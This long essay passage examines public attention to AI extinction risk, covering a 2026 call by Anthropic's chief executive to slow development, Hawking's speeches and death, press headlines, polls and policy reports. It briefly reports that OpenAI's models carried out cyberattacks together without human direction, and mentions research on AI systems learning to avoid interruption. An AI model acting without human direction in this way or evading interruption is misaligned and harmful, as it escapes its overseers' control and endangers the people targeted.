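On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called on the industry to slow its development of more capable models. He worried that AI systems would start improving themselves faster than companies could control them, and cited cyberattacks that OpenAI's models had carried out together without human direction. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Amodei proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global agreement including China.

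Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to admit such evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," but made no promise about xAI. Grech (2026) remarked in the Substack commentary *Dario Is Right* that the three words required nothing of Musk.

On a podcast on Monday, September 14, Musk said the danger was "very significant at this point" and that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI say their models are very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". Citing his competitors' employees is a better argument than the one he made in 2017 and 2018, when he asked audiences to trust his own view of the technology over that of the experts, because people who work on the models have seen them and have little to gain from calling them dangerous.

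Trump rejected the proposal at once. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. On the day of Musk's podcast appearance, Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Musk had spent heavily to support Trump and had once run a department for him, but Trump still dismissed the warning.

Critics of the industry were also suspicious. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. The same doubt applies more strongly to Musk, who had committed his company to even less.

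By 2026, Musk was no longer the main figure in the news coverage. The news that year was a researcher's resignation and an essay by the head of an AI lab, and Musk's agreement was a detail. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted him as one of three chief executives who wanted a slowdown, and The Times of Israel described him in its headline as echoing a rival. In August 2017, by contrast, when researchers organized a letter on autonomous weapons, Fortune put Musk's name ahead of theirs.

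## Hawking's last warnings, his death and what followed

By 2018 Musk's critics could dismiss his warnings as serving his companies. That was much harder to do with Stephen Hawking, who ran no business and whose main commercial interest in the subject was book sales. Hawking also spoke about AI less often. From October 2016 until his death on March 14, 2018, his main statements were three speeches, in Cambridge, Beijing and Lisbon, and an interview with Wired.

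### What Hawking said

On October 19, 2016, the University of Cambridge opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research institute. At the launch, Hawking argued that there is "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, so computers can in theory match human intelligence and exceed it (Hawking, 2016, *LCFI Launch*).

He began with the benefits, saying that AI might help people undo some of the damage industrialization had done to nature, and that they would surely try to use it to eradicate disease and poverty. He said creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilization, but also the last if people failed to learn how to avoid the dangers. He named autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, economic disruption and, at some later time, an AI with a will of its own that conflicts with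 ours. Only the last of these is clearly an existential risk, though permanent oppression could become one.

Hawking concluded that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which. This is an exaggeration, though it sounds balanced, because it leaves out the outcomes in between. AI could turn out like electricity, a huge change with some serious harms. The speech took only a few minutes, and Hawking did not explain why an AI would develop a will or why people could not control it.

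Hawking ended cheerfully, saying that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014 and that he was "very glad that someone was listening to me". Two years after these remarks, Musk complained to Joe Rogan that nobody had listened. But Musk had asked for regulation, which is much harder to get than a research center.

In late April 2017 Hawking opened a mobile internet conference in Beijing by video. Hawking (2017), in *霍金最新演讲*, repeated his line about AI being either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity, and added that people should do all they could to make sure it benefited them and the environment. He answered eight questions from Chinese scientists, investors, technology executives and internet users. The South China Morning Post (2017) placed the speech in the context of the race between Chinese technology companies and their Western rivals, which Hawking's call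 for AI to benefit everyone did not address.

Hawking gave the Lisbon speech on November 6, 2017, at Web Summit, a large technology conference. Feedzai, a company that sells AI for detecting fraud, had invited him. He again appeared by video, to more than 15,000 people, according to Techsauce's *Stephen Hawking Delivers Keynote at Web Summit Opening Night* (2017). He reused several sentences from Cambridge almost word for word, but the tone was somewhat warmer. The National's *AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'* reports that he called himself an optimist and thought people could create AI "for the good of the world", but that they needed to identify the dangers, manage them as well as possible and prepare well in advance.

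Hawking was gloomiest in the Wired interview, published a few days before the Lisbon speech. He told the magazine, "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether." He reasoned that since people already design computer viruses, someone will design an AI that improves and copies itself, and that this would be a new form of life.

This differs from the paper-clip argument, in which careful designers give a machine the wrong goal. In Hawking's version, one reckless or malicious person is enough to cause the disaster, even if the leading laboratories follow good practice. But he did not explain why people, after decades of containing most computer viruses, would fail to contain this one.

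### The headlines

The three speeches mixed hope and fear, but six of nine news reports on them have headlines that mention only the danger. The nine are not a representative sample. The BBC titled a clip from Cambridge *Stephen Hawking warns of dangerous AI*, although it quoted his line about the best or the worst thing. ShortList's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen* told readers to run for the hills. The other four are The National's report, ZDNet's *Stephen Hawking issues familiar warning to China against AI* (2017), TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns AI could ‘conceivably destroy’ civilization* and Retail Customer Experience's *Stephen Hawking claims AI will destroy humans* (2017).

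Three headlines kept both the potential benefits and the dangers of AI: Silicon UK's *AI Is ‘Either The Best Or The Worst Thing’ For Humanity*; Computerworld's *Humanity could be ‘infinitely helped’ by AI*, which continued "or destroyed by it"; and Fortune's *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill* (Detrick, 2017).

The articles were usually fairer than their headlines and showed that Hawking was undecided. At least five of the six with alarming headlines also reported something hopeful, and TechRadar's writer wrote that he had spoken "with as much optimism as he did caution".

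It may have been reasonable for editors to lead with the danger. If a famous scientist says that a technology may cure disease or may destroy civilization, the possible destruction is the news. Their mistake was dropping the uncertainty. Retail Customer Experience changed "conceivably destroyed" to "will destroy", directly above the sentence in which Hawking said that we cannot know.

Silicon UK wrote that Hawking had "mellowed" by 2016. But he had also praised the simple AI of the day in his 2014 BBC interview, so the difference may reflect the occasion more than a change of mind. In a prepared speech he could choose the balance between benefits and dangers, while an interviewer could print his most frightening answer on its own. Fortune published Price's (2017) *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the Wired interview, four days before Detrick's much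 more balanced report.

Reporters were also getting used to the warning. In April 2017, ZDNet called it "familiar" in a headline and described it in the article as a "pet obsession" that Hawking shared with Musk. Cafolla (2017), in *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will replace humans*, presented the Wired interview as the next round of the "war of words with the nerds" between Musk and Zuckerberg, although Hawking had taken no part in that quarrel. This is slight evidence that Musk's feuds affected how the press reported other people's warnings, though Cafolla also quoted Hawking's reason for his.

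Hawking also overshadowed other speakers. At the Cambridge launch, another speaker said that AI has limitations, "which present grave dangers given uncritical use", according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* (2016). She worried that people would trust machines that were not clever enough, which was nearly the opposite of Hawking's worry. The BBC, Silicon UK and ShortList all put Hawking in their headlines.

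### "Competence, not malice"

Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, seven months after he died. The Washington Times (2018) quoted two lines about AI from excerpts in a British newspaper. In one, Hawking repeated that AI could develop a will of its own. In the other, he wrote, "The real risk with AI isn't malice, but competence."

Hawking had already used the line about competence in 2015, when he answered readers' questions on Reddit. The Future of Life Institute reproduced his reply to a teacher who had asked what to tell students interested in AI. He agreed with the teacher that the media often misrepresent what people say about the subject. He said a superintelligent AI will be extremely good at achieving its goals, and "if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble".

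Hawking gave the example of a person in charge of a green hydroelectric project who finds an anthill in the area to be flooded. The person does not hate ants and may never think about them, but the ants drown. Hawking asked the teacher not to let humanity end up in the ants' position.

The anthill analogy explained the danger better than Musk did to the governors two years later, and unlike Musk's demon, it involves no bad intentions. But it fits awkwardly with Hawking's talk of a machine developing a will of its own. The dam builder is carrying out an ordinary project, and a machine could likewise harm people while doing only what its designers had asked for. Talk of a will is also open to LeCun's objection that people were confusing intelligence with autonomy. A sympathetic reader can take "will" to mean any goal the designers did not intend, but Hawking did not say so in Cambridge.

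The Washington Times writer introduced the book as a warning that "artificially intelligent beings will soon rule", though neither quoted line means that. But the writer accepted the point about competence and began to work through the example of a program assigned to protect a home. Ten of the twelve articles on the Musk–Zuckerberg quarrel had explained the risk less fully than that, which suggests that Hawking's book conveyed the argument better than Musk's feud had, at least in this one newspaper.

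Reviewers found little new in it. Michael Brooks, a British science writer, called Hawking's remarks on AI "curiously prosaic", according to Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018). Brooks picked out Hawking's statement that AI could open up advances in every area of science and society but would also bring dangers, a point Hawking had made at greater length in his Cambridge speech. Mind Matters, a website critical of such warnings, also asked whether "doomsday headlines, chasing fame" could replace deep knowledge of a subject.

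### Fame, admiration and trust

People who call Hawking a widely trusted voice may mean that he was famous, that he was admired, or that people trusted what he said about AI. Pollsters have asked about all three, and the answers differ greatly.

Hawking was famous by the standards of scientists. Raw Story's *81 percent of Americans can't name a single living scientist* (2018) described a poll by Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, from about two months before he died. Only 19% of Americans could name a living scientist. Hawking was the most common answer, given by 27% of that group, or about 5% of all Americans. The astrophysicist and broadcaster Neil deGrasse Tyson was next, named by a little under 4% of all Americans.

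Naming someone from memory is much harder than recognizing a name. In an open web poll, Tellwut's *Results* (2015), 68% of about 1,600 voters said they were familiar with Hawking when shown his name. The figure is rough because the voters chose to take part.

Hawking was also widely admired. YouGov (2016) surveyed more than 31,000 people in 30 countries and ranked him fifth among the world's most admired men and first in Britain, ahead of the broadcaster David Attenborough. YouGov attributed his rise from ninth place worldwide partly to *The Theory of Everything*, a film about his life, which suggests that people admired his story as much as his opinions.

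Early in 2018, YouGov repeated the survey with more than 37,000 people in 35 countries. Respondents picked everyone on a list whom they truly admired, then the one they admired most, and YouGov combined the two answers into a share of admiration (Smith, 2018, *Angelina Jolie and Bill Gates are the world's most admired people*). Hawking's share in Britain was 9.2%, third among men behind Attenborough and Barack Obama, according to The London Economic. Musk entered the worldwide list for the first time, in 14th place, the year after he spoke to the governors and quarrelled with Zuckerberg. The quarrel had evidently not made him unpopular, though the survey cannot show whether it helped.

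Only one poll near the time of Hawking's death asked Britons about trust in celebrities rather than admiration for them. Gale (2018), in *David Attenborough, Tom Hanks and Michelle Obama named British public’s most trusted*, reported in January that Hawking came eighth in a survey of 2,000 adults, which a finance company had paid for as publicity. Gale gives his rank but not the share of respondents who trusted him. Half of the respondents had no faith in any celebrity, and one in five said they were wary of scientists. The actors Tom Hanks and Morgan Freeman both finished above Hawking, so respondents were probably judging character rather than knowledge.

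The evidence on AI itself is thin and does not favor the claim. In December 2014, soon after Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* reports that 27% thought AI probably would end humanity and 50% thought it probably would not. Most of that 50% must still have expected full AI to arrive, because 78% of Americans thought scientists would develop it some day. Under-30s were more than twice as likely as over-65s to agree with Hawking.

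The figures show that most Americans did not share his fear, but not whether he persuaded anyone. If only 15% had held this view before he spoke, 27% would be a great success. To measure his influence, YouGov would have had to ask a second group the same question without mentioning Hawking. An experiment with a news clip about him comes closer to doing this.

In the Tellwut poll, 53% of voters said that people should pay attention to Hawking's warnings and 12% said they should not. The wording of the question, which mentioned his "exceptional track record", probably increased support. Only 41% agreed that it was dangerous to develop AI into robots, and 42% were unsure. More people were willing to listen to Hawking than were convinced, as one would expect if he drew attention to AI risk more than he changed beliefs about it.

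### A physicist's authority on AI

Even if people trusted Hawking on AI, they may have been wrong to. Galanos accepts that "expanding experts" such as Hawking are experts in their own fields but calls their knowledge of AI "questionable". In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos said more bluntly that Hawking and Musk had popularized doomsday scenarios despite "little to no AI programming knowledge". As a remedy, Galanos proposed bringing AI experts into policymaking.

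The usual reply is that an argument does not depend on who makes it. This is true, but it helps Hawking more with some claims than with others. A physicist is reasonably well placed to say that no law of nature limits intelligence to brains. Anyone can look for a flaw in his example of the ants, and programming experience would add little. But Hawking's physics did not help him judge how soon superintelligence might arrive or how hard engineers would find it to control. In Cambridge he gave no date, so he avoided a prediction outside his expertise, but his listeners could not tell how urgent the problem was.

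If it does not matter who makes the argument, as the reply holds, then Hawking's name is no reason to believe it, and the most he could contribute was an audience. Politicians and newspaper readers seldom have time to check an argument, so they go by reputation, but Galanos is right that eminence in cosmology is a poor guide to the future of computing. ShortList nevertheless told its readers to listen to Hawking on technology because "he knows his stuff", and the head of Web Summit said that "when he speaks we all should listen".

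Hawking had also worked out his position with others. When he spoke in Cambridge of "a few others" who had called for research in 2014, he was probably thinking of an article he wrote for The Independent that May with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. His line about AI as the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last, comes from that article. An AI expert had therefore put his name to the most quoted part of Hawking's message two years before the Cambridge speech, but the newspaper's headline named only Hawking.

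His credibility may also have suffered from the number of disasters he predicted, which Fortune (2018) reviewed on the day he died. In late 2016 he said humanity had about 1,000 years left on Earth, and half a year later he reduced this to 100, citing climate change, asteroids, overpopulation, epidemics and war. Live Science's *Stephen Hawking's Most Intriguing Quotes on Aliens, Women and the Future* includes his warning that a visit from aliens might go as badly for us as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. Readers who noticed that he had shortened one forecast tenfold in about six months had some reason to discount the others.

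### The death as a natural experiment

Hawking died at 76 after living for more than half a century with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Because his death was unrelated to events in AI, it looks like a natural experiment that lets researchers see what happens to attention to AI risk when a famous messenger is gone.

Hawking's death at first brought him more attention, but it is unclear how much of it went to AI, because there seems to be no count of how many obituaries mentioned the subject. Some writers did mention it. Lucy Ingham, a journalist who had heard the Lisbon speech, put his line about AI being the best or the worst thing above her tribute and wrote that the headlines had been full of doom while "the reality was more complex". Fortune, by contrast, started its review of his predictions with the need to settle other planets.

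Search data point to curiosity about Hawking himself. In Google's *The High Five*, a summary of the week's searches, the most popular Hawking quotation was the one about looking up at the stars and not down at your feet. People searched for his IQ 2.7 times as often as for his quotations in general. The summary does not mention AI, but this means little because it is only a few lines long and also covers basketball and dog breeds. Hawking was among the people whose deaths Americans looked up most that year, according to The Next Web's *Google Search Trends show off the emotional rollercoaster that was 2018* (2018).

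Searches about Hawking's disease offer a useful comparison. "What is ALS disease?" came second among Google's trending health questions of 2018, CBS News reported. *Estimating Rare Disease Incidences With Large-scale Internet Search Data* provides more detailed data from China, covering about 1.8 million search sessions on 15 rare diseases from 2016 to 2019. The researchers trained a program to separate people worried about a disease from people following the news. They found a clear peak in news-driven searches for ALS in the first quarter of 2018, which they attribute to Hawking's death. The program sorted only 68% of test sessions correctly, and quarterly figures are coarse. Still, the peak matches the timing of his death, and interest fell again afterwards.

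The comparison shows that a famous person's death can temporarily increase searches for a related subject. ALS was much more likely than AI to gain attention, because reporters could hardly write about Hawking's life without explaining his illness but could easily omit his views on AI. If searches for ALS faded within months, any extra interest in AI risk probably faded at least as fast.

*Internet Interest in Colon Cancer Following the Death of Chadwick Boseman* compared the number of searches after the American actor died of the disease in 2020 with a forecast of how many there would have been otherwise. A proper test for Hawking would use the same method. It would use search data from the months before his death on March 14, 2018, to forecast later searches about AI risk, then compare the forecast with the actual number.

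Even then the result would be hard to interpret. Three days before Hawking died, Musk said in Austin that AI was a greater danger than nuclear warheads. Four days after the death, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Both events could have led people to search for the dangers of AI, and comparing searches with a forecast from earlier data would count any such increase as an effect of Hawking's death.

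The timing of Hawking's statements also makes the effect of his death hard to measure. He made news about AI in October 2016, April 2017 and November 2017, or roughly every six months. His death put him in the headlines again in March 2018, and his book did so in October. The press therefore had Hawking stories about as often in 2018 as before, and his absence from the news began only in 2019. By then, so much else had changed that no comparison of before and after could isolate its effect. At most, his death removed one or two bursts of coverage a year, many of them repeating lines he had used since 2014 or 2015.

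### What was lost, and who was left

Much of what Hawking contributed could be reused after his death. Organizers in Sydney had shown his Beijing video again at their own conference in 2017, and others could do the same after he died. In September 2022, his publisher reissued the AI chapter, together with his thoughts on extraterrestrial life, as a £5.99 paperback titled *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* (Hawking, 2022). In a poll from late 2020, more than two years after his death, 5% named Hawking as a living scientist (Research!America, 2022).

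But Hawking could no longer respond to events. When OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it was withholding its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, reporters could not ask him whether this was sensible or a stunt. He could not sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, or explain why he would not. Nor could he correct people who misread him, as he had done for the teacher on Reddit. His old quotations about AI being the best or the worst thing for humanity fit any news about AI, so they don't help anyone judge it.

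He was also an unusual messenger. Gates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had expressed alarm in 2015, but both moved away from that view before Hawking died. In a September 2017 interview with The Wall Street Journal's magazine, Gates said that he disagreed with Musk and that people need not panic about losing control of AI. Wozniak reportedly told a business conference in early 2018 that he no longer shared Musk's and Hawking's fears.

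Gates may have changed his mind less than it seemed. In the 2015 statement that the University of Georgia AI Institute reprinted, he expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, and to become a concern only "a few decades after that". That view is consistent with telling people in 2017 not to panic. But he had also written that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned, and by 2017 he presented himself as disagreeing with Musk. Journalists who wanted a famous person to repeat Hawking's warning could no longer rely on either man.

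Researchers were available to speak to the public, and they had more to say. Russell gave a widely watched talk on safer AI in 2017, and that November he appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny killer drones. In *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers published in October 2019, he argued that machines should be uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. Hawking never offered such a specific proposal. Martin Rees, the astronomer who had helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was closer to Hawking in standing and published a book on humanity's prospects in the same month as Hawking's.

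Neither was nearly as famous. Hawking's death did little harm to the quality of the argument, since Russell understood the subject better and could answer technical objections. It did more harm to efforts to reach people who do not read about AI. In January 2026 a quarter of Americans said they could name a living scientist, according to Research!America's *Can You Name A Living Scientist?* (2026). No AI researcher was among the ten names they gave most often. Hawking was still on the list, as was Musk, each with 2% of the answers.

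## What press, Twitter and opinion data show about attention to AI risk

Several researchers have counted tweets, news articles and poll answers over longer periods, though nobody can isolate the effect of Hawking's death on public attention. The counts show no sign that attention to existential risk from AI fell after he died or after Musk's quarrels, and the longest news series shows a rise. The data are much weaker evidence about who or what caused that rise. Polls also show that many Americans were uneasy about AI a generation before either man warned about it.

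### How a warning spread on Twitter

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, studied tweets from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people began to associate AI with risk. They found that people mostly had existential risk in mind, and that this idea became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attribute the change to experts who took public positions rather than to any actual disaster.

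The date fits the first wave of warnings. In October 2014 Musk likened developing AI to summoning a demon, and that December the BBC broadcast its interview with Hawking. Neri and Cozman cite the BBC's report, so by "experts" they probably mean people like Hawking, one of Galanos's "expanding experts", as well as AI researchers. The two studies may therefore be describing the same few people, even though Neri and Cozman credit experts with raising the alarm and Galanos finds experts largely missing from the debate.

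Neri and Cozman explain the change with Kasperson and colleagues' theory of the social amplification of risk. The process usually starts with an event, such as a reactor leak, but here it started with statements, since no machine had done anything like what Musk and Hawking feared. Reporters and editors then gave more space to Musk's remark about a demon and Hawking's warning about the end of the human race than to Musk's call for oversight or Hawking's praise for the AI of the day.

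On Twitter, any reader could pass the message on with a joke or an endorsement. Readers also interpreted it through what they already knew, which for many meant the Terminator films. Some people then acted on the warning, and the results count as secondary effects in the theory. Neri and Cozman mention new companies and institutes, and policy work at the White House. OpenAI is an obvious example. Musk and others announced it in December 2015, which put the dangers of AI in the news again.

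The theory helps explain how people could become alarmed without an accident, although accidents involving automated systems had already happened. Neri and Cozman cite reports on the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and on a faulty trading program that disrupted the market in August 2012. Both happened well before the association between AI and existential risk took hold. Perhaps they didn't prompt it because few people thought of trading software as AI.

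The evidence that the speakers caused the change is mostly timing. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also came out in 2014, as did *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer. Neri and Cozman note that reconstructing how the message traveled from account to account would take a network analysis. Without one, we can't tell whether people were repeating Musk or had read the book he recommended. We also have no comparison, because no unknown person issued the same warning at the same time.

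Twitter users were not representative of the public either, and a tweet that links AI with extinction may be a joke. Some users were concerned about other risks, such as sex robots, which feminist groups and religious conservatives opposed for different reasons. Existential risk dominated the tweets about risk, but it may not have dominated the tweets about AI as a whole.

### Musk in the British press

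*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined British news coverage of AI in general, using 760 articles that six mainstream outlets published over eight months. Nearly 60% were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives (Oxford Internet Institute, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources*, 2018). The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation.

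About a third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was six times the number from government and nearly twice the number from universities. A follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts*, puts the academic share at around 17%. Academics were a minority in the coverage but not absent from it, though the figure covers academics of every kind and all AI stories, not only those about existential risk.

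Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, or about 91 of the 760. This is a lot for one person, but the figure measures how prominent Musk was in news about AI, not how prominent his warning was. He was also in the news for Tesla, Neuralink and OpenAI, so the 12% could include a report on a Tesla crash that mentioned him or an article that only compared another founder to him.

About seven in eight articles did not mention Musk, which limits the claim that his feuds made the issue personal. The feuds cannot have turned British coverage of AI as a whole into a story about him, but they could have done so for coverage of existential risk. If only one AI article in ten dealt with that subject, Musk could have appeared in every one of them without being mentioned in more than 12% of all AI articles.

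Brennen and colleagues were more worried about the commercial promotion of AI than about catastrophe. They found that the press often repeated companies' self-interested claims and presented AI as the answer to problems from cancer to coffee delivery, seldom asking whether it was the best answer. Right-leaning outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasized discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy. Musk's critics accused him of pushing aside these last three topics, but at least part of the press was covering them.

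An experiment by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi also counts against the accusation. It found that stories about existential risk do not distract people from AI's immediate harms, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025). The result concerns readers' worries. An editor with room for one AI story may still have chosen one about Musk over one about a biased algorithm, and neither study measured how often that happened.

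### Whether attention fell

Eight months of coverage is too little to show a trend, and the most useful source for one is a count by Brigitte Nerlich of the University of Nottingham in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023). On June 8, 2023, Nerlich searched the news archive Nexis for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005.

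Nerlich writes that interest rose from around 2017, but according to the description of the accompanying graph, the rise began suddenly after 2018. A rise from 2017 would coincide with Musk's speech to the governors and his quarrel with Zuckerberg, while a rise after 2018 would have begun after Hawking's death. Either way, his death did not lead to a lasting fall in the number of articles. Nerlich suggests that progress in machine learning and growing ethical concerns about algorithms probably caused the rise, and does not credit either man.

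A search for "existential risk" probably undercounts the first wave of warnings. In 2014 Musk spoke of an "existential threat" and Hawking of the end of the human race, and the search would miss an article that quoted only those words. Part of the later rise may come from journalists adopting a phrase that academics had used for years. An archive such as Nexis can also grow as it adds publications, which would raise the count even if no newspaper used the phrase more often.

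Nerlich's figures are counts, so even if they were perfectly accurate, they would not show what share of the news about AI concerned existential risk. Coverage of AI was itself growing quickly, so the share could have fallen while the count rose. Suppose that in one year newspapers publish 10,000 articles about AI and 100 of them discuss existential risk, and that some years later they publish 40,000, of which 200 discuss it. The count has doubled, but the share has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. The count is the right measure of how often readers came across the subject, but judging whether fear of extinction dominated the discussion of AI requires the share.

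Neither measure shows whether readers were interested. Web searches come closer, because people choose to make them, but the search data from around Hawking's death mainly concern him and his illness. Google's public search figures also have the opposite weakness to Nerlich's. They measure a term's popularity relative to all searches, so they could stay flat even as more people looked it up.

Nerlich also read about 200 British newspaper articles, which show who was delivering the warning. The earliest, from 2007, was about a television series whose guests included Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Martin Rees was prominent in the coverage for some time after he and two colleagues set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. Musk appeared more often from 2015, alongside Rees and Bostrom. British readers had thus met an eminent outsider who worried about AI, Rees, before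 Musk became a regular name in the coverage. Some tabloids had also made fun of the subject, calling the Cambridge center the center for "Terminator studies" five years before Musk and Zuckerberg fell out.

After Hawking's death, news about AI risk came from other people. The philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, in 2020. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about the technology. That May, hundreds of executives and academics signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nerlich writes that discussion of existential risk "explodes" in that year, so much of the total of 2,000 may come from the last few months it covers. By then, many of the leading speakers built AI systems themselves.

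### Traces in policy documents

Politicians are a smaller but more powerful audience than newspaper readers. Galanos traced the celebrities' statements in places including Britain and the European Union, where it is easy to see what happened to them.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes "Professor Stephen Hawking and others", who had written that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The "others" were his co-authors on the 2014 article, including Russell, whom the committee named in a footnote.

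The quotation takes up one sentence in an introductory passage on whether machines will ever have general intelligence. The committee's chapter on ethics deals with other matters, including how to check that a system works as intended, how it reaches its decisions, bias, privacy and legal liability. Its main proposal was a standing commission on AI. The members said they took up the subject because they had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and it could not produce one. They did not give Hawking's warning as a reason, though it may have made them more curious.

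AI experts were also well represented in the inquiry. The committee took 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses, including academics in robotics and AI, and visited Google DeepMind. Its report describes work by DeepMind and Oxford researchers on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI system without it learning to avoid interruption. Part of the problem Hawking was worried about was therefore presented to Parliament as an engineering problem. Galanos's finding that experts were missing does not fit this inquiry, though it may fairly describe the exchange of celebrity statements in the press.

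The European Parliament's draft resolution on robotics, from May 2016, used stronger language. It warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare, this could threaten their ability to control their own creation and "to ensure the survival of the species". The passage is close to the warning Hawking gave the BBC, but it names nobody, so any influence from him or Musk is harder to trace.

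Nevejans (2016) made the connection in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee. The study says that Gates, Hawking and Musk had revived an old Western fear of robots, "not without justification", and then refers to the passage in the draft. But Nevejans, a French legal scholar, finished the study in October 2016, five months after the draft, so it is not evidence that the drafters had the three men in mind. The study also traces the fear to the myth of the golem and to an earlier warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy. It recommended dropping the term "smart robot", because a frightened public might hold back the industry.

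The European Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on February 16, 2017. The final version still said that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, but it no longer mentioned the survival of the species.

A House of Lords committee set the subject aside more openly in April 2018, a month after Hawking's death. It reported that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". *Artificial Intelligence*, a response from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, objected that Hawking, Musk and Gates all took the danger seriously, and that a dozen AI experts had signed a letter with them. Galanos shows that the celebrities' words reached legislators, but in these documents they affected only an introduction or a preamble, not the recommendations.

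### What people believed

Polls on AI mostly measure belief, not salience. The Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports telephone interviews with 1,005 US adults in the spring after the first wave of warnings. Sixteen percent were very worried and 28% somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day pose a risk to the human race's existence, a total of 44%. Only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and 35% had heard nothing at all.

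Monmouth found no substantial difference in worry between people who had heard more about AI and those who had heard less. If news of the warnings had frightened people, the first group should have been more worried. However, education could have hidden an effect of the news, because college graduates had heard much more about AI than other people and were much less worried, at 28% against 54% of those who had not gone beyond high school. On another question, 33% of people who had heard a lot about AI thought it would do more harm than good, compared with 51% of those who had heard nothing, which is the opposite of what alarming press coverage would produce.

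Monmouth took that second question from a 1987 survey by Cambridge Reports. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good was 39% in 1987 and 42% in 2015, a difference within the margin of error. Pessimism was thus about as common before Musk and Hawking spoke as after. The share who expected more good than harm fell from 20% to 11%, but that drop could have happened at any time in those 28 years.

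Two years after Monmouth's poll, the polling company Morning Consult asked Americans 39 questions about AI. Scherer (2017) reports in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* that 50% agreed that AI was humanity's greatest existential threat, almost exactly what Musk had said at MIT, and 31% disagreed. But only 38% of the same respondents called AI unsafe, according to Morning Consult's *What Americans Are Most Worried About When It Comes to Robots*. At least 12% must therefore have agreed with the statement without calling AI unsafe, so some of the agreement cannot have meant much.

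In the poll, 69% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI performing surgery, and 57% said they would be less likely to support AI research if machines might become smart enough to control humans. Morning Consult concluded in its own article that Americans feared machines outpacing humans less than they feared a robot surgeon. The evidence for this is weak because the first question was about discomfort and the second was about support for research, and a person can be uneasy about something and still want research on it to continue.

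The third large survey came from GovAI, the Oxford program that Allan Dafoe directed. GovAI surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and published the results in January 2019. Its *High-level machine intelligence* asked them to imagine machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, and then to choose the overall effect they expected such machines to have on humanity in the long run. Thirty-four percent expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 18% did not know.

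The table compares these surveys with the one YouGov conducted after Hawking's BBC interview.

| Survey | What respondents were asked | Answer closest to fear of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2014 | Whether they agreed with Hawking that full AI could end humanity | 27% thought it probably would |
| Monmouth University Polling Institute, spring 2015 | How worried they were that AI could one day threaten human existence | 44% very or somewhat worried |
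| Morning Consult, spring 2017 | Whether AI is humanity's greatest existential threat | 50% agreed |
| GovAI, 2018 | The most likely long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 12% extremely bad, possibly extinction |

The figures in the last column nearly double in just over two years, then fall sharply around the time Hawking died. Differences between the poll questions explain this pattern better than changes in public fear of AI. People can worry about something they consider unlikely, so Monmouth's wording is likely to produce a high figure. Morning Consult asked people to accept or reject a statement, and many people tend to agree with statements pollsters give them. GovAI made respondents pick a single outcome. A respondent who thought extinction had a one in five chance would have been worried in Monmouth's poll but would probably have chosen a milder answer in GovAI's.

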